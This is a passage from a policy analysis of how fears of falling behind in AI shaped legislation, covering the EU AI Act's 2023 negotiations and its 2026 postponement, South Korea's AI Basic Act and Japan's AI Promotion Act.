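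Brennen's counts also bear on the federal threats. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025, though the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. States without new laws had more federal broadband money at stake on average ($921 million against $742 million), which would fit a fear of losing it. But this is weak evidence, because the gap reverses if California is counted among the states with new laws, as Brennen expected it would be by the end of the year.

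### What the data can't pick up

Pham and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each bill, so they would miss Wiener's August 2024 cuts to SB 1047 and any clause that a sponsor dropped to calm a worried governor. This is the most serious gap for judging whether an argument weakened a bill, because comparing the latest versions across states doesn't show how each bill changed between drafts.

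The timing of a study matters nearly as much. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, point out that many diffusion studies are snapshots of a policy's spread. Parinandi and colleagues' data end in 2022, and the data from Kim and from Pham and colleagues end in 2025, all before New York adopted most of SB 53's wording. The finding that copying across states is rare was fair for those years, but it may already be out of date for frontier laws.

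States also influence each other's AI laws without sharing wording. Maclachlan (2025), in *California's AI laws are setting national trend*, reports that states are borrowing California's principles but not adopting its laws wholesale. The R Street Institute complains in *AI Policy Contagion* that bad ideas on AI are "contagious", and low text-matching scores don't refute that, because an idea can spread in different words. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by scoring how far each policy addresses a list of subjects, whatever its wording. That method would catch State C, but it measures relevance rather than strictness.

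None of these studies, including those from 2026, measures the effect of the race argument. Their variables are party, income, unemployment and neighbours' laws, and nobody has recorded whether legislators heard that companies would leave. Schiff and Schiff randomised the emails that legislators received, but measured only the legislators' interest. A researcher could go through hearing records, mark which bills drew warnings about departing companies and compare how much each was cut afterwards. But lobbyists save those warnings for the strictest bills, which have more to cut. The researcher would therefore have to compare bills that started out about equally strict, and with so few binding laws on the books, there may not be enough such bills yet.

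## EU member states and the rewriting of the AI Act

The EU publishes its proposals and negotiating positions, which makes it easier to follow how the AI Act changed between drafts. Counts of American bills rarely capture such changes. National governments have twice used the race argument against the Act. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep it from imposing binding duties on developers of foundation models, but the final law kept them. In 2025 and 2026, a wider group of governments and companies asked for more time, and lawmakers postponed the rules on high-risk AI. The regulation postponing them took effect six days before most of those rules would have started to apply.

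### The joint paper of 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each amend the proposal and then negotiate a common text. The AI Act had reached these negotiations by autumn 2023, and the hardest dispute was about foundation models, which the law now calls general-purpose AI models. These are large models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that other companies build products on. Parliament wanted binding rules for their developers.

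In November, Italy, France and Germany circulated a paper against such rules, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted a law that would let European companies emerge and carry the EU's values "in the global race of AI". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Each developer would publish a model card describing the model's size, intended use, limits and results on tests for bias and security. Sanctions would not apply at first, and could follow only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the problem, and only after an impact assessment.

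Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* describes the three countries' position as a U-turn, and Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that Parliament's officials walked out over the change of approach. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, explained the position to Reuters by saying that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology "if we want to play in the top AI ..." (quoted by DailyAI).

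France, Germany and Italy could not block the law alone, because a blocking group in the Council needs at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. But the three countries have about 47 percent, so they needed only one ally.

Mistral, a Paris company less than a year old, and Aleph Alpha, its closest German counterpart, both developed foundation models and pressed for lighter rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that lawmakers should regulate how people use general-purpose models instead of the models themselves, according to TIME's *Mistral AI*. DataEthics.eu's *How the EU became world champion in democratic regulation of artificial intelligence* credits Mistral with turning the French president, Emmanuel Macron, against parts of the draft. Macron wanted voluntary rules like those in the United States and Britain, where Mistral had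 its main competitors.

It isn't obvious that binding rules would have put Mistral behind those competitors, because an American company selling in the EU would have had the same duties. But the same compliance costs would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing and paperwork cost €2 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 20% of revenue at a firm earning €10 million and 0.1% at a firm earning €2 billion.

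A rule that bound only the largest developers would have solved this problem and fallen mostly on American companies. Yet the three governments opposed any "two-tier approach". They feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if only the largest had to follow the rules, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. The Commission had used the same trust argument for years in favour of regulation, but the three governments used it to argue for applying the same weak rules to every developer.

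### What the compromise kept

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after almost 40 hours of talks. The table compares it with the joint paper.

| Subject | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | A model card for every foundation model | Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, plus a public summary of training data |
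| Most capable models | No extra duties | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| Codes | The code of conduct contains the rules | A code of practice is one way to show compliance with binding duties |
| Sanctions | None at first, possible after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from a year after the duties begin |
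| Supervision | A governance body could check model cards | The Commission's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models |

The governments lost on the two tiers, the point on which their paper was firmest, and on voluntary rules. The Act still resembles their plan in that its documentation duty is similar to their model card and its year without fines is similar to their observation period. After that year, however, the Act allows fines even without repeated breaches.

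Smaller European developers gained from the negotiations, but mostly through the tiered design that their governments had opposed. Parliament's text of June 2023 would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, whereas the final law requires this only of developers in the top tier. It also exempts freely released, open-source models below that tier from most of the documentation, which suited Mistral because it gave several of its models away. The threshold for the top tier is still a tenth of the one in the American frontier laws.

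Macron criticized the deal three days later at an event in Toulouse. "We are very far from the Chinese and the Americans," he said, and warned that Europe might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023). He also said that Europe could choose to regulate "much faster and much more strongly than our main competitors", according to Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*. He mentioned the deal alongside Mistral's funding round of almost €400 million in the same week, French Tech Journal reports.

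His remarks are the best-known European version of the race argument, but they came too late to shape the text. France could still have tried to stop the law, but all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024. That month Mistral announced a deal to offer its models to Microsoft's customers in return for computing power, which hurt its image as Europe's alternative to the American companies.

The race argument had powerful supporters in 2023, including the leaders of the EU's three largest economies. But the proposal they supported would have removed duties outright, and Parliament, whose agreement the law needed, rejected it. The proposal would also have helped very few firms. The next time governments made the argument, they asked for less, and many more organisations stood to benefit.

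### From a refusal to a proposal

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI started in February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models started in August 2025. Most of its duties on high-risk AI systems were to start on 2 August 2026.

Between the law's adoption and that date, competitiveness became the EU's main economic theme. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, wrote a report for the Commission in September 2024. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a research briefing for the European Parliament, quotes his warning that excessive burdens can "hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". The Commission responded in February 2025 with a programme to simplify EU law in general.

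Calls to postpone the AI Act began soon afterwards. In June 2025, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE published detailed recommendations, and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked for a pause. In July, more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop". The Commission refused, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications.

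On 16 September Draghi himself called for a pause. He said the early stages of the law had gone fairly smoothly, but the high-risk stage should wait until Europe better understood its drawbacks. In October the member states' leaders asked the Commission for "ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital rules, and on 18 November France and Germany jointly requested a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission published its proposal the next day. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat.

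Draghi's speech can only partly explain the proposal, because the Commission had already planned a package on digital rules for the end of 2025 and opened its call for evidence the day he spoke. The Franco-German request came a day before the proposal, too late to have shaped it. Pressure from governments and companies throughout the year is more likely to have mattered than any single appeal.

### What the 2026 regulation changed

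The proposal became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Rule | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in hiring, education, credit, policing and similar fields | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
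| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The postponement also means that some systems can permanently avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The new regulation confirms that selling one unit before the duties start covers every later unit of the same type. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore sell it unchanged in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties. The delay gives companies 16 more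 months to launch such systems. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

AI that performs a safety function in a machine could have faced both the AI Act and the EU's separate machinery law. The regulation exempts these machines from most of the AI Act, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Parliament had wanted to do the same for every product covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, and several business organisations had asked for AI rules in regulated sectors to go through each sector's own law. The final text moved only machinery, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Makers of other products may still get relief, since the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product laws already give equal protection.

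A narrower definition of "safety component" may matter just as much. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component, and the regulation excludes systems used solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance, unless their failure would endanger people. Makers have some control over whether their systems are excluded, because the definition depends on the purpose the maker intended.

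The ban on intimate images, by contrast, made the Act stricter. The Commission had not proposed it. The Council and Parliament each added a version in March 2026, a few weeks after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had flooded the social network X with sexualised pictures of real women. The ban covers tools built to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as general image generators that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and whose makers haven't taken reasonable precautions. As with the American laws on companion chatbots, legislators tightened some AI rules after a scandal while loosening others in the name of simplicity.

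Lawmakers also rejected or softened several of the Commission's other cuts:

- The Commission wanted to drop the duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. Parliament insisted on a duty to support such training, though without any required level.
- Companies that decide their own system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in a public database. The Commission had wanted to end this, and lawmakers shortened the form instead.
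- Companies may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias only when it is strictly necessary. The Commission had proposed a looser test.

The Commission estimated that ending the training duty would have saved businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half of the package's total savings. The delay would save them between €68 million and €204 million. These sums are small beside the €791 billion that the EU's information and communications sector added to the economy in 2022, so it's hard to believe they would decide where a company settles. But the Commission admitted in 2025 that the original estimate of compliance costs may have been too low.

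### Late standards or fear of rivals?

A simpler explanation for the delay is that the rules were not ready to apply. The AI Act tells companies to manage risks, use suitable data and keep systems accurate, but leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request to explain how to meet a legal requirement. A company that follows them counts as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but they were still missing that autumn. Companies could legally have complied without them, but would have had to work out for themselves what was enough.

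The official documents cite both competitiveness and delays in implementation. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) begins with the aim of strengthening the EU's competitiveness, then turns to missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The recitals of the final regulation, which set out the reasons for the law, focus almost entirely on the delays. According to them, these delays would have raised costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. Only one of the 47 recitals mentions competitiveness, and none mentions the United States, China or any other rival.

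Lawyers write recitals partly with courts in mind, so the recitals aren't conclusive. But the stated reason reflects badly on both the Commission, which had ordered the late standards, and the member states, which had missed the deadline for naming their authorities. That makes it more believable than a general appeal to competitiveness would be.

The consultations support the same conclusion. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that 77.5 percent of companies developing AI in one consultation named the timetable and the missing standards as their main difficulty. Companies have an interest in a delay, and those that answer consultations are not a random sample. Public authorities raised the same concern, which is stronger evidence because a city government that uses AI to handle benefit claims has no foreign competitors. Small firms were less troubled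 by the standards, which 18 percent of those on a special panel named among their greatest difficulties, while 30 percent named uncertainty about which rules applied to them.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had also said in June 2025 that she would not rule out a delay if the standards weren't ready. That was before the company leaders' letter and three months before Draghi's speech. In July the Commission refused an open-ended two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. In November it proposed a shorter pause that was tied to the standards and did not cover those models. The November proposal therefore looks less like giving in to pressure.

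The adopted text fits the standards explanation less well. Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk duties would have started six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. If it had confirmed this on 1 January 2027, hiring tools would have had to comply from July. Parliament and the Council dropped that link and kept only the final date, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready much earlier. A legislature concerned only with the missing standards would have kept some way to start sooner. However, a fixed date is easier to plan for, and some groups that wanted the link, such as the small-business association SMEunited, saw it as a way to get more time.

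DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) calls for settling the timetable first, so that lawmakers can then look at how well the law is working and "where it needs to be improved". The industry group used the missing standards to argue for a pause, and treated the pause as a step towards changing the rules themselves.

Opponents of the delay, including consumer groups and some standards bodies, argued that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The Commission's staff conceded that it could also postpone the law's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because applying the rules without support might prove unworkable or extremely expensive. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, saying the changes were technical, but not everyone accepted that description.

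The earlier calculation helps to show why missing standards and the fear of losing business are hard to separate as reasons for delay. Suppose the high-risk rules are worth 5 to the EU over ten years. A 16-month delay loses about 0.7 of that, or somewhat more once the systems that permanently escape the rules are included. Now suppose there is a 4 percent chance that business worth 100 leaves, and that half of this chance comes from the confusion caused by missing standards. Waiting for the standards removes an expected loss of 2. Late standards thus make the fear of losing business more reasonable, and a government that accepts either argument will choose the same delay. However, missing standards would have justified some delay even if Europe had no rivals.

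On this evidence, the late standards explain most of the timing, and concern about competitiveness explains why the Commission was ready to reopen the law so soon after its adoption. If the standards had arrived in April 2025, the governments that wanted a pause would have had only the argument that failed in 2023. The deadline also now favored a delay. Without a deal in 2023, Europe risked having no law, because elections were due the following June, whereas without a deal in 2026 the original rules would have started in August. Even lawmakers who disagreed about everything else in the package therefore had a reason to agree on the delay, and Parliament's two lead committees backed their version by 101 votes to 9. Colorado had postponed its own high-risk law in a similar rush the summer before.

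### Pressure from Washington

Some critics saw a third cause, pressure from the United States. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That same month, President Trump threatened tariffs over such rules. In November, the Financial Times reported that the Commission had discussed changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. Five days after the proposal appeared, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to looser digital rules.

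American companies also asked for changes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The final law uses both dates, but they were already the latest possible dates in the Commission's proposal. The association was less successful on marking AI-generated content. The Commission proposed giving companies with existing systems six months, the association wanted twelve, and lawmakers gave four.

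The regulation did not change the duties on general-purpose models, which bear directly on OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. This suggests that American pressure did not drive the changes, because if it had, the biggest concessions should have gone to the biggest American companies. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation also left unchanged the AI Office's enforcement powers, which started on 2 August 2026. In one respect those companies now face a stronger regulator, because the AI Office gained sole charge of most AI systems that run on their developer's own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties.

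The delay mainly helps organisations that use AI in sensitive decisions and companies that build it into products, many of them European. American threats may have made the Commission keener to show that it was cutting rules, but they do not explain well why it chose these rules.

### Do member states compete with each other?

The rivals in these disputes were all outside the EU. Macron compared Europe with the United States, China and Britain, and Draghi compared it with "other blocs". France, Germany and Italy might have competed to host Europe's leading AI company, but they wrote a joint paper instead. In the United States, by contrast, governors worry about competition from another state, Texas. The difference arises largely because the AI Act is a single regulation that applies in every member state.

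The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states without national versions. A developer that moves from Paris to Milan has the same duties, so p, the chance that business leaves because of the rule, is close to zero for moves within the EU. No national parliament can lower the duties to attract a company, and national parliaments mostly cannot raise them either. A government that wants weaker rules has to persuade Parliament and a majority in the Council to weaken them for every member state, including its competitors.

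This is roughly what American supporters of preemption want, a single rule for the whole market. In Europe, it shifted the race argument from what countries might lose to one another to what Europe might lose to the rest of the world.

In September 2025 Italy became the first member state to pass a broad AI law of its own, two years after signing the paper against binding rules for foundation models. The law requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, makes harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and obliges professionals such as lawyers to tell clients when they use AI. It also sets aside up to €1 billion to invest in companies in AI and related technologies. By its own terms, it adds no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. Italy was strict in areas that the EU law leaves open, mainly criminal law and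 the professions, and competed for companies by offering investment. Some American states seem to compete this way too, if Parinandi is right that they compete mainly through what they offer the industry.

Enforcement leaves more room for competition, because member states set the detailed rules on penalties within EU limits and choose the authorities that check high-risk systems. The risk is visible in the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which gives the leading role to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office. Critics have long accused Ireland, which hosts several American technology companies, of being too lenient with them. Companies have less to gain from choosing a lenient country under the AI Act, because each country's authority can act against high-risk systems sold on its own territory.

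The member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. The documents suggest that this was due to a lack of resources rather than a deliberate attempt to seem friendly to business. Many governments told the Commission that they lacked money and skilled staff, since they compete with private employers for the same experts. They asked it to centralise more supervision in the AI Office, whereas a state trying to attract companies with lenient enforcement would want to keep that power. The Commission estimated that national governments would need at least 117 full-time staff to supervise systems built on general-purpose models, against 55 at the EU level. The difference is worth only about €3.7 million a year, so the shortage of experts was probably a harder problem than the shortage of money.

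Governments that missed the deadline still affected the outcome, because their lateness became one of the two official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The postponement applies equally in countries that had met the deadline. The late countries helped weaken a rule that all 27 member states share, and there is no sign that any of them intended to, so this was not a race to the bottom.

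European companies mostly want rules to vary less between countries. Mistral AI, which writes about winning "the AI race" in its policy proposals, wants Europe to help companies grow across all 27 member states. Such a company gains little from a lenient regulator at home if it also has to deal with 26 others abroad.

The 2026 regulation does give member states one new way to compete. It lets each of them decide whether companies may test high-risk AI in real conditions in products such as cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. A state that allows tests must write detailed rules for them and notify the Commission, but a carmaker could reasonably move its trials, and the engineers who run them, to the country with the easiest rules. Every member state must also have a regulatory sandbox, an official scheme for supervised testing, by August 2027. Companies can choose where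 to test but must meet duties on products wherever they sell them, so the rules on tests and sandboxes are the parts of European AI law over which one member state could most easily lose business to another.

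## South Korea and Japan, two laws from the same fear of falling behind

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, and it took effect on schedule on January 22, 2026, while the EU was postponing high-risk rules with similar aims. Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties, five months after the Korean vote. Officials in both countries justified their laws by the need to keep up in AI, but Korea's law imposes binding duties and Japan's imposes almost none.

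### What the Korean law requires

Most of the Korean law is about helping industry. Of the 46 entries in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) official English list of the law's articles, 17 concern developing AI and supporting the companies that make it, and six put duties on companies. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a review for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, lawmakers boast that 80 to 90 percent of the Act is promotion.

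The labelling duty affects the most companies. They must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and clearly disclose when AI made an image, video or recording that people could mistake for real. For other content, an invisible label in the file's metadata can be enough (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

"High-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk AI, covers systems that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, transport and hiring. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET's English translation of the law, also lists the assessment of school pupils. Operators must check before launch whether their system qualifies. If it does, they must be able to explain its results, plan how to protect users, provide for human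 oversight and document what they did, according to Cooley. They need only "make efforts" to assess its impact on fundamental rights.

In January 2026 the government said that no service in Korea counted as high-impact. It took the category to mean fully automated systems, so self-driving cars might qualify later.

The last set of duties covers the most powerful models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same as in the American frontier laws and ten times the EU's. Developers above it may have to identify and reduce risks over the system's whole life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act. The duties apply only if the model also uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. In January,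 the Korean government believed that no model in the world met all the conditions. California's law uses the same threshold and does cover the leading developers, so the extra conditions probably explain the difference. Korean officials called these safety duties a world first, although the EU's duties on its top tier of models had applied since August 2025.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, for failures such as not telling users about AI or ignoring an order to correct a violation. A foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won must appoint a representative in Korea, and the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of that revenue. The EU's maximum is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The Korean ministry can also halt a service that threatens safety, which could cost a company far more than the fine.

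The ministry has even suspended fines, and the investigations that could lead to them, for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* called this a "de facto deferral of regulation".

### The same argument for and against delay

Opponents of the Act made the usual race argument. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports on a National Assembly hearing in February 2025 where industry speakers described the Act and other regulations as obstacles to AI. The headline also calls for a grace period of two to three years. "Golden time" implies that Korea has a short chance to catch up and that rules would waste it. In September, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, warned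 that parts of the Act risked "constraining innovation" and recommended narrowing the Act's definition of an AI system. One lawmaker proposed delaying the whole Act until January 2029.

Start-ups complained mostly about not knowing what the law required. Jie (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* that some firms delayed products because they couldn't tell whether the rules covered them. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, 98 percent were not prepared for the law. The figure is evidence of confusion, but it doesn't show how many would have lost business to foreign rivals. A start-up could also be unprepared because it expected the government to give way.

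The government answered with a race argument too. Jie quotes Lim Mun-yeong, a vice chairman of the presidential AI strategy council, as saying the government couldn't put the law off forever because that "would only undermine Korea's competitiveness in the global AI race". Officials argued that settled definitions would spare companies disruption later. They also hoped Korea could shape global norms by moving early, while the United States was deadlocked and the EU was revising its rules.

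This is close to Smuha's race to regulate, in which the first country gains only if foreign companies can't ignore its market and its own companies learn to comply early. But Korea's market is much smaller than the EU's. If 98 percent of start-ups had taken no formal steps towards compliance, as Jie describes the survey, they had learned little by the time the law took effect. An anonymous law professor in Seoul told Jie that the effort felt like "a policy race for headlines". Vietnam and Taiwan have since adopted AI laws, but that isn't evidence that Korea influenced them.

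Lim made the statement in January 2026, more than a year after the Assembly passed the Act, so it can't explain why the Act exists. At most it helps explain why the government kept the start date. The Act's text is somewhat better evidence of the original motive, because its stated purposes include strengthening national competitiveness as well as protecting people's rights and dignity.

In December 2025 the ministry compromised, refusing to suspend the duties but promising to suspend the fines, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Lee attributes the suspension to calls for more time and to delays to the EU's law. The timing better supports the first reason. The ministry floated a grace period in its draft decree of September 8 and settled on at least a year in the draft of November 12, a week before the European Commission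 formally proposed its own delay. Korean officials could have been following the debate in Europe, but there was no formal proposal yet for them to copy.

The earlier calculation shows why a government might settle on duties without fines. Suppose the law is worth 5 to the government, with 2 coming from moving early and settling the definitions and 3 from protecting people. If the fines frighten companies enough to cause an expected loss of 6, the government drops the law. Suspending the fines might cut that loss to 1. Some companies would then ignore the duties, so the protection might be worth only 1, but the 2 for moving early would remain. The law would be worth 3, more than the loss of 1, so the government would keep it. On this reading, the race with other jurisdictions explains both why the government kept the duties and why it suspended the fines.

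### Korea since January 2026

The Assembly has kept amending the Act, mainly to promote AI. Changes that took effect on July 21 support people who have trouble using AI and require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) in the Korean business newspaper 이데일리. Another amendment requires government-funded projects to share the AI training data they produce through a public platform, according to 이 (2026), *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*.

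Proposed amendments would tighten some of the companies' duties and loosen others. Members introduced nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Kim Sung-won, of the conservative People Power Party, wants the state to designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do, and a third would count AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact. Two others would ease labelling rules, one by exempting simple edits such as colour correction, and the other, from Ahn Cheol-soo of the same party, by making developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service operators responsible for visible notices.

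The labelling bills respond to real confusion. Companies had sent 461 online questions to the ministry's help desk by late September, 212 of them about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). For example, under the ministry's guidelines, a company that chooses an invisible label must still tell users about the AI at least once in text or speech, which removes much of the reason to choose it. A Korean company would have the same questions even if it had no competitors abroad.

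The race argument returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing the development of frontier AI so that safety measures could catch up. Bae Kyung-hoon, Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, replied that Korea couldn't risk slowing down. He argued that slowing down means something different for a country that is behind and still has to build new markets than for one already in front. 안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'*, also quotes him as saying that speed and safety are not alternatives and that AI needs brakes that work.

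The national AI committee took the same position on October 1. 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*, reports that the committee rejected a slowdown on the grounds that Korea has to chase the United States and China while competing with the countries around third place. It proposed speeding up verification and control instead. So far, Korean officials have cited the race as a reason not to slow development, but they have not, at least openly, used it to argue against the safety duties in the Act.

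The ministry must soon decide whether to start fining companies. The suspension lasts until at least January 22, 2027, and officials said at the outset that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. In July, Lee still treated the question as open but argued against an extension, preferring a phased timetable with higher penalties. The ministry has since begun rewriting its guidelines on what counts as high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January and has promised to publish them by the middle of 2027 at the latest, according to 서울신문's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If the work runs late, the ministry would have to fine companies under criteria it had already decided to replace, so an extension would be easier.

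### Japan's law without penalties

In early 2024 Japan's government signalled that it preferred strong AI regulation. *Japan's AI Promotion Act* (Kosterit, 2025) describes this as normal at a time when President Biden's executive order on AI was in force and the EU was completing the AI Act. In Kosterit's account, major countries then came to see strict rules as a barrier to innovation, and Japan's government changed its mind as it grew worried about falling behind. The paper was written at the Purdue lab whose directors ran the email experiment on American legislators.

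A Japanese Cabinet Office group began studying AI regulation in July 2024 and published an interim summary on February 4, 2025. The AI Promotion Act largely followed the group's recommendations, and parliament passed it on May 28. The Act's central aim is to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country", a goal that Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* traces to a 2024 government white paper.

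To support that aim, a Cabinet Office summary of the Act cited Stanford University's AI Index, which ranked Japan 12th in the world for private AI investment, with a fraction of the sums invested in the United States, China or Britain. The government's Basic AI Plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, also said that Japan lagged behind comparable countries in AI investment and development, and that people and companies had been slow to use the technology.

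The Act requires almost nothing of companies. Their only direct obligation is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, which is common wording in Japanese statutes and not binding. The prime minister leads a new AI headquarters that includes every cabinet minister. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and can advise the companies involved. Japanese news outlets reported that it would probably also be able to name offenders in serious cases. Being named might hurt companies in Japan, which guard their reputations closely, but it would matter less to a foreign developer with few Japanese customers.

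The omission of penalties is the clearest sign of the race argument in the text. Kosterit and some experts say the drafters deliberately left out an enforcement mechanism to avoid discouraging investment, but this is second-hand evidence of a motive. Kosterit names no draft from early 2024 that included penalties, so it's hard to say which duties the government gave up, if it had chosen any.

The timing also fits a race to the bottom only loosely. In such a race, Japan would have followed others that had already loosened their rules, but the white paper dates from the year the EU adopted the AI Act, and Trump did not rescind Biden's order until January 2025. Korea's vote in December 2024 was also toward stricter rules. By then, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 and Draghi had warned about Europe's regulatory burdens, so Japanese officials could see where opinion was heading. But these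 were mostly arguments, and few rivals had yet weakened a law.

### Did Japan really change course?

Others see no change to explain. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* calls the provisions "not a major shift" from Japan's earlier approach, which relied on voluntary guidelines. CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* describes Japan's position as "consistent and stable" while the United States and Europe changed theirs.

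The record supports much of this. Japan issued governance guidelines for AI in 2022 and guidelines for businesses in 2024, and it promoted voluntary principles for advanced AI through the G7 group of rich democracies. In 2021 it also began removing rules that required in-person work, such as visual inspections. By the end of May 2025, it had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 provisions it targeted. That campaign started before ChatGPT existed and before anyone warned that Japan would lose a race over it.

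CSIS attributes the difference from Europe partly to when the law steps in. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system can break the law by skipping a required process, such as keeping technical documents, even if nobody is harmed. In Japan the process is voluntary, and companies are judged by whether the outcome breaks an existing law on privacy, copyright or product safety. A Japanese company that uses AI carelessly and leaks customer data still faces penalties under privacy law. The absence of fines in the AI Promotion Act therefore makes Japan look more lenient than it is.

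Kosterit's account and the continuity view can both be right. CSIS is comparing policies in 2025, so its judgment doesn't settle what ministers wanted in early 2024. Perhaps the government considered binding rules for some months and then returned to its usual method. In that case the fear of falling behind stopped a departure from tradition, which is easier than overturning one. If the government would have kept to its usual method anyway, the race argument only gave it a new justification.

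### Why the two countries chose differently

| Subject | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | A place among the top three AI powers, with protection of rights | The world's most AI-friendly country |
| Duties on companies | Labels, safeguards for high-impact AI and safety measures for the most powerful models | An effort to cooperate with the government |
| Penalties | Fines up to 30 million won, suspended until at least January 2027 | None, though the government may name offenders |
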